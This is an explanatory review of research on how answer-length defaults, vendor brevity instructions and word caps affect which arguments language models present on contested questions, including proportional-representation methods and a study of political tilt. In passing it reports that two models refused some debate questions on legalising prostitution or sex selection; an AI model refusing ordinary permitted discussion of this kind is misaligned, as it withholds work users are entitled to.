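# Do output length defaults bias which arguments language models present?

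## What sets the length of a model's answer?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models, and people ask them about contested issues such as capital punishment and gun laws. The length of an answer depends partly on the question, but also on training that favours certain lengths, instructions the company adds about length, and any length the user requests. A model's length default is how long its answers tend to be when the user doesn't specify a length. Since a short answer to a contested question must leave arguments out, the default affects how many arguments people read, and perhaps also which ones.

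Take the question whether schools should abandon uniforms. A chatbot that has to keep to 50 words might produce this:

> Schools should probably keep uniforms. They reduce bullying over clothes, create a sense of equality and help students focus on learning. Critics say uniforms limit self-expression and cost families money. A simple, affordable uniform with some free-dress days gives students most of the benefits while leaving room for individuality.

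Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, use a list of ten key points about uniforms, five for each side, where a key point is a short statement of one main argument for or against a proposition. The 50-word answer contains five of the ten. It leaves out that uniforms can harm creativity, that some are uncomfortable or sexist, that they increase conformity, that children have other ways to express themselves, and that uniforms save money. Cost is on the list twice, once for each side, but the short answer mentions only the expense, which makes a disputed point look settled.

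A 400-word answer has room for all ten points. It could compare the price of a blazer with that of a wardrobe of branded clothes, explain why some girls object to compulsory skirts, and note that a bully who cannot mock a child's jumper may still mock the shoes. It could also show how these points lead to the final recommendation, which the short version does not do.

Fifty words cannot do justice to ten arguments, and if chance decided which five went, the short answer would be poorer without being slanted. The suspicion is that chance does not decide. It comes in three versions:

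- Brevity favours majority views over minority ones. Bullying is the stock argument for uniforms, so it goes in. The objection of a small religious community whose dress the uniform forbids stays out, and it stays out of every short answer, from every chatbot.
- Brevity favours flat claims over qualified ones. "Uniforms reduce bullying" takes three words. The version that says what kind of bullying, in which schools and on what evidence takes thirty.
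- Brevity favours one-step arguments over chains of reasoning. A critic might argue that a compulsory uniform hands one shop a captive market, that the shop therefore charges more, that poor families feel the price most, and that the uniform thus deepens the inequality it should hide. Without its middle steps the argument sounds like a non sequitur.

The worry that length limits favor familiar arguments is older than chatbots. In *Manufacturing Consent*, a 1992 documentary about his criticism of the media, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained of "concision", American broadcasters' demand that guests make their point in the few minutes between commercials. He argued that a guest who repeats what everyone already believes needs no evidence, whereas an unfamiliar claim sounds absurd until the speaker has backed it up, and the format leaves no time for that. If unfamiliar positions take more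 words to explain, even an impartial editor with no wish to censor them will tend to drop them to meet a tight limit. Chomsky had no measurements to support this argument, and the reader of a chatbot's short answer, unlike a television viewer, can ask for more.

### Habits from training

A model writes in tokens, each typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. It produces one token at a time, based on all the text so far, and stops when it produces a special marker for the end of the answer. The length usually isn't fixed in advance, because the model can end the answer at any step. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, rarely ends an answer, because in current models it holds far more than a few hundred words. It matters more for how much a model can read.

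The length of a model's answers depends largely on its training. Companies refine a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, points out that these pairs imply a preferred length even though the request rarely mentions one. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages. The people or programs that pick the better answer implicitly choose a length, and a reward model, which learns to score answers from such choices, can pass that preference on to the model being trained.

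Answer length differs widely between models from different developers. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) put factual questions to 12 models. On one dataset, where the human answers averaged 68 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 78, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 540 and Phi-3-mini averaged 1,445. These are old and mostly small models, and much of Phi-3's output was irrelevant text. A more durable finding comes from 500 answers that two of the researchers marked up by hand. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional information 21% and explanations 11.5%. Models of the same family divided their text in similar ways whatever their size, which Poddar and colleagues take as a sign that the training setup matters more than size.

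The study concludes that models should give minimal answers by default to save energy. That is sensible for a question like "What is the capital of France?", but it does not carry over to opinion questions, which the study deliberately left out because it is hard to say what a minimal answer to one would be. A user who asks about school uniforms mostly wants the "additional information" and "explanations" that a minimal answer would omit.

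The best figures on default length for contested questions come from Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan. They asked eight models 28 such questions, five times each, in an experiment on which arguments remain under a length cap (an instruction to stay within a stated number of words). The table gives the average number of words per answer.

| Model | No cap | Cap of 1,000 words | Cap of 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
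| Kimi K3 | 441 | 732 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 881 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 612 | 42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 587 | 44 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 373 | 571 | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 442 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 504 | 45 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 280 | 36 |

With no cap, Kimi K3 wrote 2.4 times as much as Grok 4 on the same questions. Two details of the set-up limit what the first column shows. The request still asked for writing at a ninth-grade level and called the answer an "essay", a word that may well lengthen it. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also used the models through companies' developer interfaces, so the figures don't reflect the extra instructions that companies add in their own apps.

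### What vendors add

Those extra instructions sit in the system prompt, which the company places before every conversation and users do not normally see. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the only major laboratory to publish the system prompts of its chat apps, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). The public history of brevity instructions is therefore mostly about Claude.

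Anthropic's system prompts have shifted toward asking for shorter answers. In 2024, Anthropic instructed Claude 3 to answer very simple questions concisely and complex, open-ended ones thoroughly. Its *system prompts* of 2025 kept the rule about simple questions and called for thoroughness elsewhere. A question about school uniforms presumably called for a thorough answer. In April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a general instruction to keep responses focused and concise, and to disclose any caveats briefly. By September, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) went further, asking for brief responses that devote most of the text to the main answer, and for a high-level summary whenever someone wants an explanation, unless that person specifically requests depth. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same lines.

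This wording alone gives some support to the second of the three suspicions, because it calls for brevity in disclaimers and caveats while protecting the main answer. Anthropic may have had mainly boilerplate in mind, such as the reminder that Claude is not a lawyer. But on a contested question, the other side's argument often appears in a caveat.

The November prompt also affects how much space each side gets. When a user asks for a judgement on a politician or party, such as a critique or a defence, Claude should make that case fully and then give the strongest opposing arguments "in a few sentences". When the question calls for no evaluation, Claude should leave out critics' and supporters' arguments unless the user asks for them. Both rules apply to every party, so they need not favour left or right, but which side gets more space depends on how the user phrases the request.

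Other lines in the prompts work against brevity. If a user demands a yes or no on a contested issue, Claude may decline to give one and explain why a short answer would not be appropriate. The September prompt lets Claude spread an answer over several turns and mention that it has more to add, which at least warns the reader that the answer is incomplete. It is hard to judge from the documents how these instructions combine to affect length in practice. Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers only one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes further blocks of instructions that Anthropic does not publish.

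OpenAI's help page *Controlling the length of OpenAI model responses* describes a `verbosity` setting for the GPT-5 models, which developers can make low, medium or high. The default is medium. The setting influences the level of detail but doesn't impose a limit. The page gives cost, speed and relevance as reasons to control length. None of these reasons concerns which arguments an answer should keep.

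### Requests and hard limits

A user can override most of this by asking for a length, though how well that works has changed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gave models word limits based on the shortest of three strong models' answers to the same request. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded its limit 49% of the time. In the 2026 experiment, every model's average length was under every cap. At the 50-word cap, the averages ranged from 36 to 49 words, and the large differences between the models' default lengths nearly disappeared.

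In the middle column of the table, every model told to write no more than 1,000 words wrote more than it did with no length instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled its output. A cap evidently works as a hint about the expected length as well as a limit. The realised length, the number of words a model actually writes, therefore has to be counted rather than inferred from the instruction.

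Very tight length limits can leave an answer with no useful content. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* includes four replies from one model to a person who wants help with handwriting. The reply was 456 words with no limit, and 70, 31 and 12 words under limits of 80, 40 and 20. The 12-word reply is a cheerful agreement to help, with no advice.

Unlike these controls, which influence what the model writes, a hard token limit simply cuts the answer off. If a developer sets `max_output_tokens` to 120, the model stops at 120 tokens, even in mid-sentence. This is called truncation, and it removes whatever comes last, regardless of content. In about 19% of the answers that Poddar and colleagues annotated, the core answer was not at the beginning, usually because pleasantries came first. An essay that sets out one side and then the other would lose the second side. For requested limits,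 OpenAI's help page suggests telling the model to write "Need more room" if the space is too small, which could also help with hard limits.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models produce long reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. In two DeepSeek models that Poddar and colleagues tested, this reasoning took up between 52% and 74% of all tokens. OpenAI controls it with its own setting, `reasoning.effort`, which for GPT-5.2 ranges from none to extra high. A model can consider ten arguments in its reasoning and include only three in its answer, so neither the token cost nor the waiting time shows how much of a debate the answer covers.

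Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company changed both kinds of length in Claude Code, its programming tool, in spring 2026. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector so that they could switch back, but most stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. People apparently keep the default they get, even when many of them dislike it.

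Opus 4.7 tended to be verbose, so on 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten its visible output: "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." Anthropic also limited text between the tool's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

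A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and Anthropic says the line caused it in combination with other changes to the prompt. The evaluation also measured code quality, so it offers no direct evidence about viewpoints. Still, an instruction only about text length made the work worse, and the first round of tests missed the effect. Anthropic did not reverse the general brevity instruction it gave its chat apps that same week, and that instruction's successor was still in force in November. A missing argument about school uniforms is harder to detect than bad code, which tends to fail a test eventually.

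## What would a fair short answer leave out?

Every short answer leaves arguments out, so to tell whether an omission is biased, we need to know what an unbiased answer of the same length would omit. One baseline picks arguments at random. Another, from voting theory, entitles groups of people to a share of the words in proportion to their size. Both leave out a lot when the answer is short, but they treat small groups differently.

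### Thinning and skew

Suppose a question has ten arguments, eight from the majority and two from a minority. Ten is realistic, since the list that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used has 243 key points for 28 topics, or about nine per topic. A long answer gives all ten arguments. A shorter one gives only k of them, chosen at random. Each argument then has a k in 10 chance of inclusion, and the minority supplies 20% of the arguments on average, as in the long answer.

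This kind of loss is thinning, in which a shorter length reduces every argument's chance of inclusion by the same proportion. In skew, some kinds of argument lose a larger proportion than others. In a two-argument answer, thinning cuts every argument's chance from 100% to 20%. If each majority argument instead had a 22.5% chance and each minority argument only 10%, the answer would still contain two arguments on average, but the minority's share would have halved.

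Thinning cuts every argument at the same rate, so it preserves any bias the long answers already had. If one argument appears in 90% of long answers and another in 30%, halving both rates leaves 45% and 15%. The short answers keep the three-to-one imbalance of the long ones, so their length did not cause it.

Minority arguments can also be missing from many answers even when their average share stays steady. At k = 2, a majority argument takes the first place with a chance of 8 in 10 and, if it does, another takes the second with a chance of 7 in 9, so neither minority argument appears in 56 cases out of 90.

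| Arguments in the answer (k) | Minority's average share | Chance that neither minority argument appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 62% |
| 5 | 20% | 22% |
| 8 | 20% | 2% |

No single two-argument answer can give the minority its average share of 20%. The minority gets nothing 62% of the time, half the answer 36% of the time and the whole answer 2% of the time. Most readers would never learn that the minority had any arguments, even though the lottery was fair.

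It therefore takes more than one short answer to tell whether a model omits arguments at random or favors one side, because random omissions would vary between answers. If the model chose at random, the chance that five separate two-argument answers would all omit the minority is about 9%, so a model that does this on question after question is probably not choosing at random.

Rules that require each answer to be fair on its own can be impossible to satisfy at these lengths. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, adapted one such rule from US employment practice to summaries of tweets. It counts a group as under-represented if its selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. With two places to fill from the ten arguments, every possible answer fails this test. If both places go to the majority, the selection rates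 are 25% for the majority and 0% for the minority. If each side gets one, the rates are 12.5% and 50%, so the majority is under-represented. If both go to the minority, the rates are 0% and 100%. With five places, an answer with four majority arguments and one minority argument passes, because both rates are 50%.

Random selection is still a useful baseline for judging a real summary. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes an audit of ten statements that an older algorithm had picked to summarise an online public consultation. Infrastructure and transit made up 21% of the contributions but none of the ten statements. Ten random draws from a large pool would miss a topic of that size about 9% of the time. Urban planning and environment made up 16% of the contributions and five of the ten statements. Random draws would give it five or more only about 1%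 of the time, so that result is harder to attribute to chance.

A chatbot shouldn't choose its arguments at random. In an answer about school uniforms, the discomfort of some uniforms would then be as likely to appear as bullying. Random choice also ignores that some arguments take more words than others.

### A claim to words

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, treated the decision about what to include as an election. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has long dealt with how to elect a committee that represents voters proportionally. Here the candidates are statements, including any that a language model could write, and the committee is a short list of them, called a "slate". If n people share a slate of k statements, a group of n/k people who agree deserves one of the statements.

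Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They collected the views of 100 US residents and distilled them into five statements, then matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100. Of the people in the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

Five statements can fill 50 words or 500, however, so the method has no control over length. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the number of statements with a budget of B words. Each of the n people controls B/n of them. A group of S people can then claim a statement of c words if

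S ≥ c · n / B

rounded up to a whole person. Put another way, the share of people a statement needs equals the share of the answer it takes up. Twenty words are a fifth of a 100-word answer, so they need the support of a fifth of the people.

| | 50-word answer | 100-word answer | 400-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support needed for a 20-word statement | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Support needed for a 60-word chain of reasoning | does not fit | 60% | 15% |

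A view that 15% of people hold and that takes 60 words to explain would qualify for a place in the 400-word answer but not in the shorter ones. Its supporters could get it into the 100-word answer by cutting it to 15 words, but they would probably have to leave out the middle steps or the qualifications. So even a rule designed for proportional representation drops small groups and long arguments from short answers, and it rewards people for stating their views flatly. All three suspicions about brevity would be partly true under this rule.

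As the answer gets shorter, the 15% group loses its claim entirely while a 60% group keeps one, which is skew by the definition above. Evidence that models skew their short answers is therefore not enough to tell whether they treat anyone unfairly. That also depends on how large the skew is and whether it goes beyond what group size and argument length would explain.

The full requirement is called cBJR, a version of "balanced justified representation" in which statements have costs. It assumes that each person would rate any statement on a scale, say from strong disapproval to strong approval. A slate satisfies cBJR if one can match every person to one statement on it in such a way that:

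- the matching is balanced, so that a statement of c words gets c·n/B people, give or take rounding;
- no group has a justified complaint. A group has one if it is large enough to claim some statement, all its members would rate that statement at or above a certain level, and every one of them rates their matched statement below that level.

This guarantee is fairly weak, since one satisfied member is enough to defeat a group's complaint. A group below the threshold is not guaranteed a place, but its statement may still be included as long as this leaves no larger group with a justified complaint.

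Boehmer and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a slate:

1. Start with everyone unrepresented and set the required approval level to the top of the scale.
2. For a given length, have a language model write a statement that as many unrepresented people as possible would approve at that level. The algorithm may collect several candidates.
3. Predict how each unrepresented person would rate each candidate, and take the candidate with the most approvers.
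4. If it has at least c·n/B approvers, add it to the slate and remove that many people from the pool, starting with the keenest. They have spent their words.
5. If it has too few, try another length. When the lengths run out, lower the approval level and start again, until everyone has a statement.

Suppose 100 parents share a 100-word answer, one word each, and 45 of them give top marks to a 20-word statement that uniforms reduce bullying. Including that statement uses up the words of 20 of these parents. The other 25 still have 25 words for another statement, perhaps about concentration in class. Parents in a scattered minority may have to wait until the approval level required for inclusion drops, and then share a vaguer statement that more people can accept.

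If the model's writing and predictions are perfect, the result always satisfies cBJR. If the model makes mistakes, a group must be larger to be guaranteed representation. Suppose the model finds only statements with 80% of the best possible support. A group then has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large, so a 20% threshold becomes 25%. Models also tend to write less than their limit allows, which has a similar effect because a model that searches only among shorter statements can miss a good longer one. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm working with such imperfect answers can do much better.

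### How well the rule works in practice

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), a system built to test the method, uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to both write and predict. Three of the four test sets each contained 80 patients' reviews of a drug and had a budget of 160 words, so each patient controlled two words. The fourth contained suggestions from 41 people for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had a budget of 164 words, so each person controlled four.

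The table compares PROSE with four simpler methods. The ratings run from 1 to 6 and estimate how well each person's matched statement captures their opinion. The last column gives the share of 100 test statements that would have given some group a justified complaint. Both columns show the range over the four test sets.

| Method | Average rating | Justified complaints |
|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.39–3.87 | 5–19% |
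| Sort people into clusters, write one statement for each | 2.79–3.28 | 17–37% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 2.76–3.20 | 20–34% |
| One prompt containing everyone's opinions | 2.75–3.10 | 13–65% |
| One prompt naming only the topic | 2.54–3.15 | 19–68% |

PROSE had the highest average score on every test set, and 14 of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. The single prompt with everyone's opinions instructed GPT-4o to give each opinion space in proportion to its support, but it still left many more groups with a complaint than PROSE did. Asking for a proportional answer was evidently not enough to get one, at least from a model of that age. The version limited to five statements used two to three times as many words as PROSE and still scored lower, so the extra length did not make up for dividing the words less well.

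GPT-4o also produced these scores, though with a separate and more elaborate prompt, and no reviewer or resident rated the slates. A check against real votes was encouraging. For 84% of 51 Bowling Green participants, the scoring prompt rated the comments they had voted for higher, on average, than those they had voted against.

Boehmer and colleagues also found that language models tended to rate short, generic statements more favourably when judging whether a person would agree with them. To counter this, PROSE subtracts up to one point for lack of detail. Its slates were still fragmented. One slate on birth control has 14 statements, including two nearly identical ones that the pill works well once the early side effects pass, and its last statement is the single word "Disappointing."

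The cause is partly the order of the steps. A long statement often gets strong support from most of a group but falls just short of the number of supporters it needs at a high approval level. A shorter statement then satisfies a few members of the group, who leave the pool. When the approval level falls, the long statement has too few supporters left, though it would have had enough if those members had stayed. A long argument can lose this way even if the whole group likes it.

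### Equal space, prevalence or evidence

cBJR shares out words by prevalence, the share of a stated population that holds a view. Boehmer and colleagues defend this with a case of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. Suppose a slate gives each opinion a statement of the same length, a tenth of the budget. Everyone can find their own view on it, but the paper calls such a slate "highly misleading", because the two opinions take up equal space despite their unequal support. cBJR would give the majority opinion nine-tenths of the words, so 90 words against 10 in a 100-word answer.

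Equal space is not obviously wrong, though. A reader who wants to know what people think needs the proportions, but one trying to make up her own mind about school uniforms needs the best case on each side, and most of those 90 words might be repetition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, make this point about product reviews. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative 33% are spread evenly over four. A strictly proportional summary can score well by mentioning a popular topic twice. Li and colleagues prefer a rule close to thinning, under which the summary is equally likely to cover the content of each review, whichever side it comes from. One sentence can cover many similar reviews, so the summary doesn't need to repeat the majority's point.

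Equal space depends on how one counts views. If opponents of uniforms split into three camps and supporters stay in one, opponents get three-quarters of the answer. Allocating space by prevalence requires choosing a population. PROSE had 80 reviews to work from, but a chatbot has no given population, and parents in Britain and the United States may disagree about uniforms. Researchers have mostly left the choice open. Dash and colleagues define both equal and proportional representation and decline to call either better. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) lets users set any target distribution, although its tests use the proportions in the source text.

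A third standard allots space by strength of evidence, and it underlies the most serious objection to worrying about lost arguments at all. Journalists who give equal time to scientists and to people who deny well-established findings create "false balance", the impression of a live debate where the evidence favors one side. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science coverage, quotes Boyce Rensberger's advice that balance means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". *Paracetamol in pregnancy* finds the same fault in coverage of the US president's September 2025 warnings about the painkiller, which news reports set beside scientists' rebuttals as if the two were equally valid. On this view, a short answer should leave out a fringe claim about vaccines, and a researcher who counts the omission as bias is mistaken.

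Dividing space by the evidence seems right for vaccines, but it settles less than it appears to. Evidence can show whether uniforms reduce bullying, but not how much a child's freedom to dress as she likes is worth, and many contested questions depend on values of that kind. The evidence standard also doesn't favor a view just because most people hold it. If nine people in ten believe something false, most of the space goes to the tenth person's view, which would not happen under the prevalence standard.

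A short answer can also include a view without giving it much weight. Li and colleagues point out that a model can show how common a view is with words such as "most" or "a few", instead of with the amount of text. "A few researchers disagree" takes four words, far fewer than a proportional share of the text.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) suggests that plain words may work better than giving one side more room. In three laboratory studies, a total of 887 people watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates of vaccination facing three deniers, and others saw five facing one. The lopsided panel did not measurably reduce the deniers' damage to viewers' attitudes, even in the study where every guest spoke. A short warning about false balance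 before the debate did reduce it. The participants were highly educated and watched a debate rather than reading text, so the result applies only loosely to chatbots. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that readers infer the weight of a view from how much room it gets.

Developers have not chosen between these standards either. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI does not specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The document's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives each side one paragraph of similar length, which looks more like equal space. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also counts an answer as biased if it omits some legitimate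 viewpoints when the user has not asked for one side. Taken literally, this would make almost any 50-word answer biased.

Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot answers the same question many times, so it can include a small group's view in some answers and not others. A group with 5% support has a proportional share of five words in a 100-word answer, too few for a 20-word statement. If its statement appeared in one answer out of four, the group would get its five words on average. Li and colleagues propose a test based on a similar idea, which checks whether each group is over-represented as often as it is under-represented across many summaries. A model could pass that test and still leave three readers in four unaware of the group's view, since most people ask only once.

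## Which arguments do models keep when told to be brief?

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan ran the most direct test so far of whether models pick their arguments at random, so that people who ask the same question get different ones. They asked eight models 28 questions on topics ranging from capital punishment and cannabis to compulsory voting. Each model answered each question five times under each of five word caps (50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000) and five times with no cap. Two models refused some questions about legalising prostitution or letting parents choose a child's sex, which left 6,645 of the planned 6,720 answers.

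The models selected arguments quite consistently, and their selections leaned in one political direction. The published figures do not show that short answers leaned more than long ones.

### Scoring an answer

The 243 key points come from ArgKP, a dataset built from short arguments by crowd workers. A professional debater wrote at most seven key points for each side of each topic. The abolition of nuclear weapons has the fewest, with three across both sides.

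An LLM judge, a language model that labels the answers of other models, compared every answer with every key point on its topic. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, and it made more than 57,000 of these comparisons, each with one of three verdicts:

- asserted, if the answer makes the point as a claim, however briefly;
- dismissed, if the answer mentions the point only to counter it;
- not mentioned.

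This study measures coverage as the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts, so points the answer dismisses don't count. For example, the sentence "Some say uniforms stifle self-expression, but pupils can express themselves through art or sport" dismisses a key point against uniforms and asserts one in their favour, that children have other ways to express themselves. Only the second counts towards coverage. An answer that raises every argument on both sides but rebuts all of one side's would therefore score only about 50%.

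Two people independently labelled 200 of the same comparisons. The judge agreed with them 93.5% and 93% of the time, and they agreed with each other 90.5% of the time. Agreement was lowest on dismissals, where the judge matched the two people in 80% and 82% of cases and they matched each other in 78%. The counts of asserted points are therefore about as reliable as human labels would be, and the counts of dismissed points are rougher.

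The scoring is lenient toward short answers, since "Uniforms reduce bullying" gets the same verdict as a whole paragraph on the evidence. The key points are also all one-line claims. The experiment therefore measures whether models keep an argument's main claim under a length cap, but not whether they keep its qualifications and intermediate steps.

### How much survives

Coverage rose with the length cap for every model, but no model averaged more than 58.4%, even with a 1,000-word cap. The table groups answers by their actual length because some models use much less of the allowed length than others. The averages are plain means over the eight models.

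| Realised length | Average coverage | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 words | 29% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25.2% | Kimi K3, 32.8% |
| 100–150 words | 37% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32.4% | Grok 4, 39.7% |
| 150–200 words | 39% | Gemma 4 31B, 34.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42.1% |
| 300–500 words | 46% | Qwen3.7-Plus, 41.5% | GPT-4o, 49.5% |

On a topic with nine key points, an answer of up to 100 words makes two or three of them, and an answer of 300 to 500 words makes about four. Much of the extra length goes into developing points instead of adding them. Each key point gets roughly six to eight words at the 50-word cap and 14 to 26 with no cap, estimated by multiplying each model's average answer length by the average share of an answer that one key point takes up. Around a third of the words in a typical answer introduce the topic, link paragraphs or state a conclusion, without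 putting forward an argument.

The models differ little once their answers are equally long. At the 1,000-word cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 8.7 percentage points more of the debate than Grok 4, but it also wrote about three times as much. For these eight models, an answer's length predicts its coverage better than the choice of model does.

A good answer doesn't have to include every argument. One on celibacy, for example, could leave out the ArgKP list's point that celibacy makes people see priests as holy. It matters more whether models leave out the same points every time.

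Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan looked at the four length caps from 50 to 200 words, which together gave 20 answers per model and topic. For each model, they sorted the key points into four tiers.

| Tier | Rule | Share of key points, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Asserted in at least three of five answers at every cap | 13–22% |
| Contextual | Reaches three of five at some caps but not others | 22–30% |
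| Marginal | Asserted at least once, but never in three of five | 17–28% |
| Absent | Never asserted in any of the 20 answers | 26–35% |

The table would look very different if models chose key points at random. Suppose a model asserted each point with a probability of one in three, close to the average coverage of these short answers, and chose afresh for every answer. A given point would then be missing from all 20 answers with a probability of (2/3)<sup>20</sup>, or 0.03%. It would appear in at least three of the five answers at a single cap 21% of the time, and at all four caps about 0.2% of the time. Of the 243 key points, on average fewer than one would fall in the core tier and fewer than one in the absent tier. The real models put at least 13% of the points in the core tier and at least a quarter in the absent tier, so someone who asks one of them the same question again will mostly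 get the same arguments.

Cutting answers from 200 words to 50 preserves core points but removes many others. It is harder to say whether this loss is skewed, meaning that it falls on a particular kind of argument. Points absent from the short answers may also be absent from the long ones, since even 1,000-word answers omit at least 40% of key points on average. The study doesn't report how many absent points return when the word limit is removed. The absent tier also includes points that a model raised only to dismiss.

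The size of the core depends on how many of the five answers a point must appear in. If two are enough, the core grows to between 22% and 30% of the list, and if four are required, it shrinks to between 7% and 17%. Core size also depends on how consistent a model is between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the smallest core and varies the most, and across the eight models, core size and variation between runs have a rank correlation of −0.85. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan reasonably do not treat a small core as evidence that a model is more selective.

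### Which side the surviving arguments favour

The study places the debates on two political axes. The social axis runs from libertarian (more personal freedom) to authoritarian (more weight for order and tradition), and the economic axis runs from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each labeled which side of a debate belongs at which end, and the researchers kept the labels that matched, after checking them by hand. Nineteen topics are on the social axis and nine are on the economic one.

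These labels do not always match party politics. Legalising cannabis and keeping the right to bear arms both count as libertarian, and wanting the government to subsidise space exploration counts as economically left.

Tilt measures how far an answer's emphasis leans to one side, and is compared with the lean already in the reference list. ArgKP has 89 libertarian key points and 83 authoritarian ones, and 41 on the left and 36 on the right, so a model that treated every point alike would score slightly above zero. The priority tilt gives a core point a weight of three, a contextual point two, a marginal point one and an absent point zero. The elaboration tilt weights each point by how much of the answer it takes up.

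| Measure | Lengths included | Social tilt (libertarian is positive) | Economic tilt (left is positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the list itself | – | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Priority | Caps of 50 to 200 words | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Elaboration | Caps of 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and no cap | +0.23 | +0.31 |

These are averages, but all eight models scored above the baseline in every column. The social tilt in priority ranged from +0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, much larger than run-to-run noise. Grok 4's economic tilt of +0.09 is too close to the baseline to mean much, and when the researchers measured plain coverage under the short caps, Grok 4 fell slightly below it. Weighting the tiers differently left the direction of the tilt and the ranking of the models almost unchanged. The numbers have no natural unit, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan advise against treating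 them as absolute measures of bias.

The order of the arguments leans the same way. In answers with a cap of 150 words or more, or no cap, the first argument was libertarian 62.5% of the time on social topics and left-wing 57.3% of the time on economic ones. This matters most when an answer is cut off, because the side that comes first remains.

Models also dismissed the argument that opened an answer more often when it was authoritarian (9.6% of the time) than when it was libertarian (2%). The gap was smaller on economic topics, where they dismissed 5.4% of right-wing openings and 2.4% of left-wing ones. When dismissed arguments were excluded, the balance of space shifted further towards the libertarian side for all eight models. It also shifted further left for six models and slightly right for the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.

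The social result holds up when one checks how the questions were worded, and the economic result holds up less well.

The left-wing answer is yes on six of the nine economic topics. Three of those six are questions about subsidising journalism, space exploration and vocational education. A model that tends to argue for whatever the question proposes would therefore look left-wing on this list. On the social axis, the libertarian answer is yes on ten topics and no on nine, so the same tendency would explain very little of the tilt on that axis.

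### Does brevity cause the lean?

The priority figures pool the four caps from 50 to 200 words, and the elaboration figures pool everything from 150 words up, so the two sets of answers overlap. Neither the main results nor the appendices report the tilt for any single cap. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan have released the answers and the judge's verdicts, which should let other researchers compare 50-word answers with uncapped ones directly.

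The social tilt is larger in the table's row for short answers, and the economic tilt is smaller. These differences may have nothing to do with length, because priority depends on how reliably a point appears and elaboration on how many words it gets. The safest reading is that these models lean libertarian and left in both short and longer answers. If the lean were the same size at every length, brevity would shorten answers that were already unbalanced without making them more unbalanced.

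A different kind of experiment suggests that shortening answers can remove ordinary facts along with slanted ones. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models three news articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked a question that any of the three could answer. They then counted the slanted facts in the answer, meaning true statements whose selection might sway a reader. Four methods meant to reduce bias lowered the count, but largely by making the answers shorter, which removed ordinary facts too.

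That is weak evidence against skew, because Lai and colleagues did not test length caps and people often disagree about which facts are slanted. They also found that models took more slanted facts from some political sides than others, and that the favoured side mostly changed between model generations.

The salience study provides even less evidence about majority and minority views, and it doesn't test the first of the three suspicions, that brevity favours majority views. Nobody ranked the 243 key points by how many people hold them, and a libertarian argument can be popular on cannabis but unpopular on another issue. In a country where most people support the death penalty, a lean towards abolition favours the minority view.

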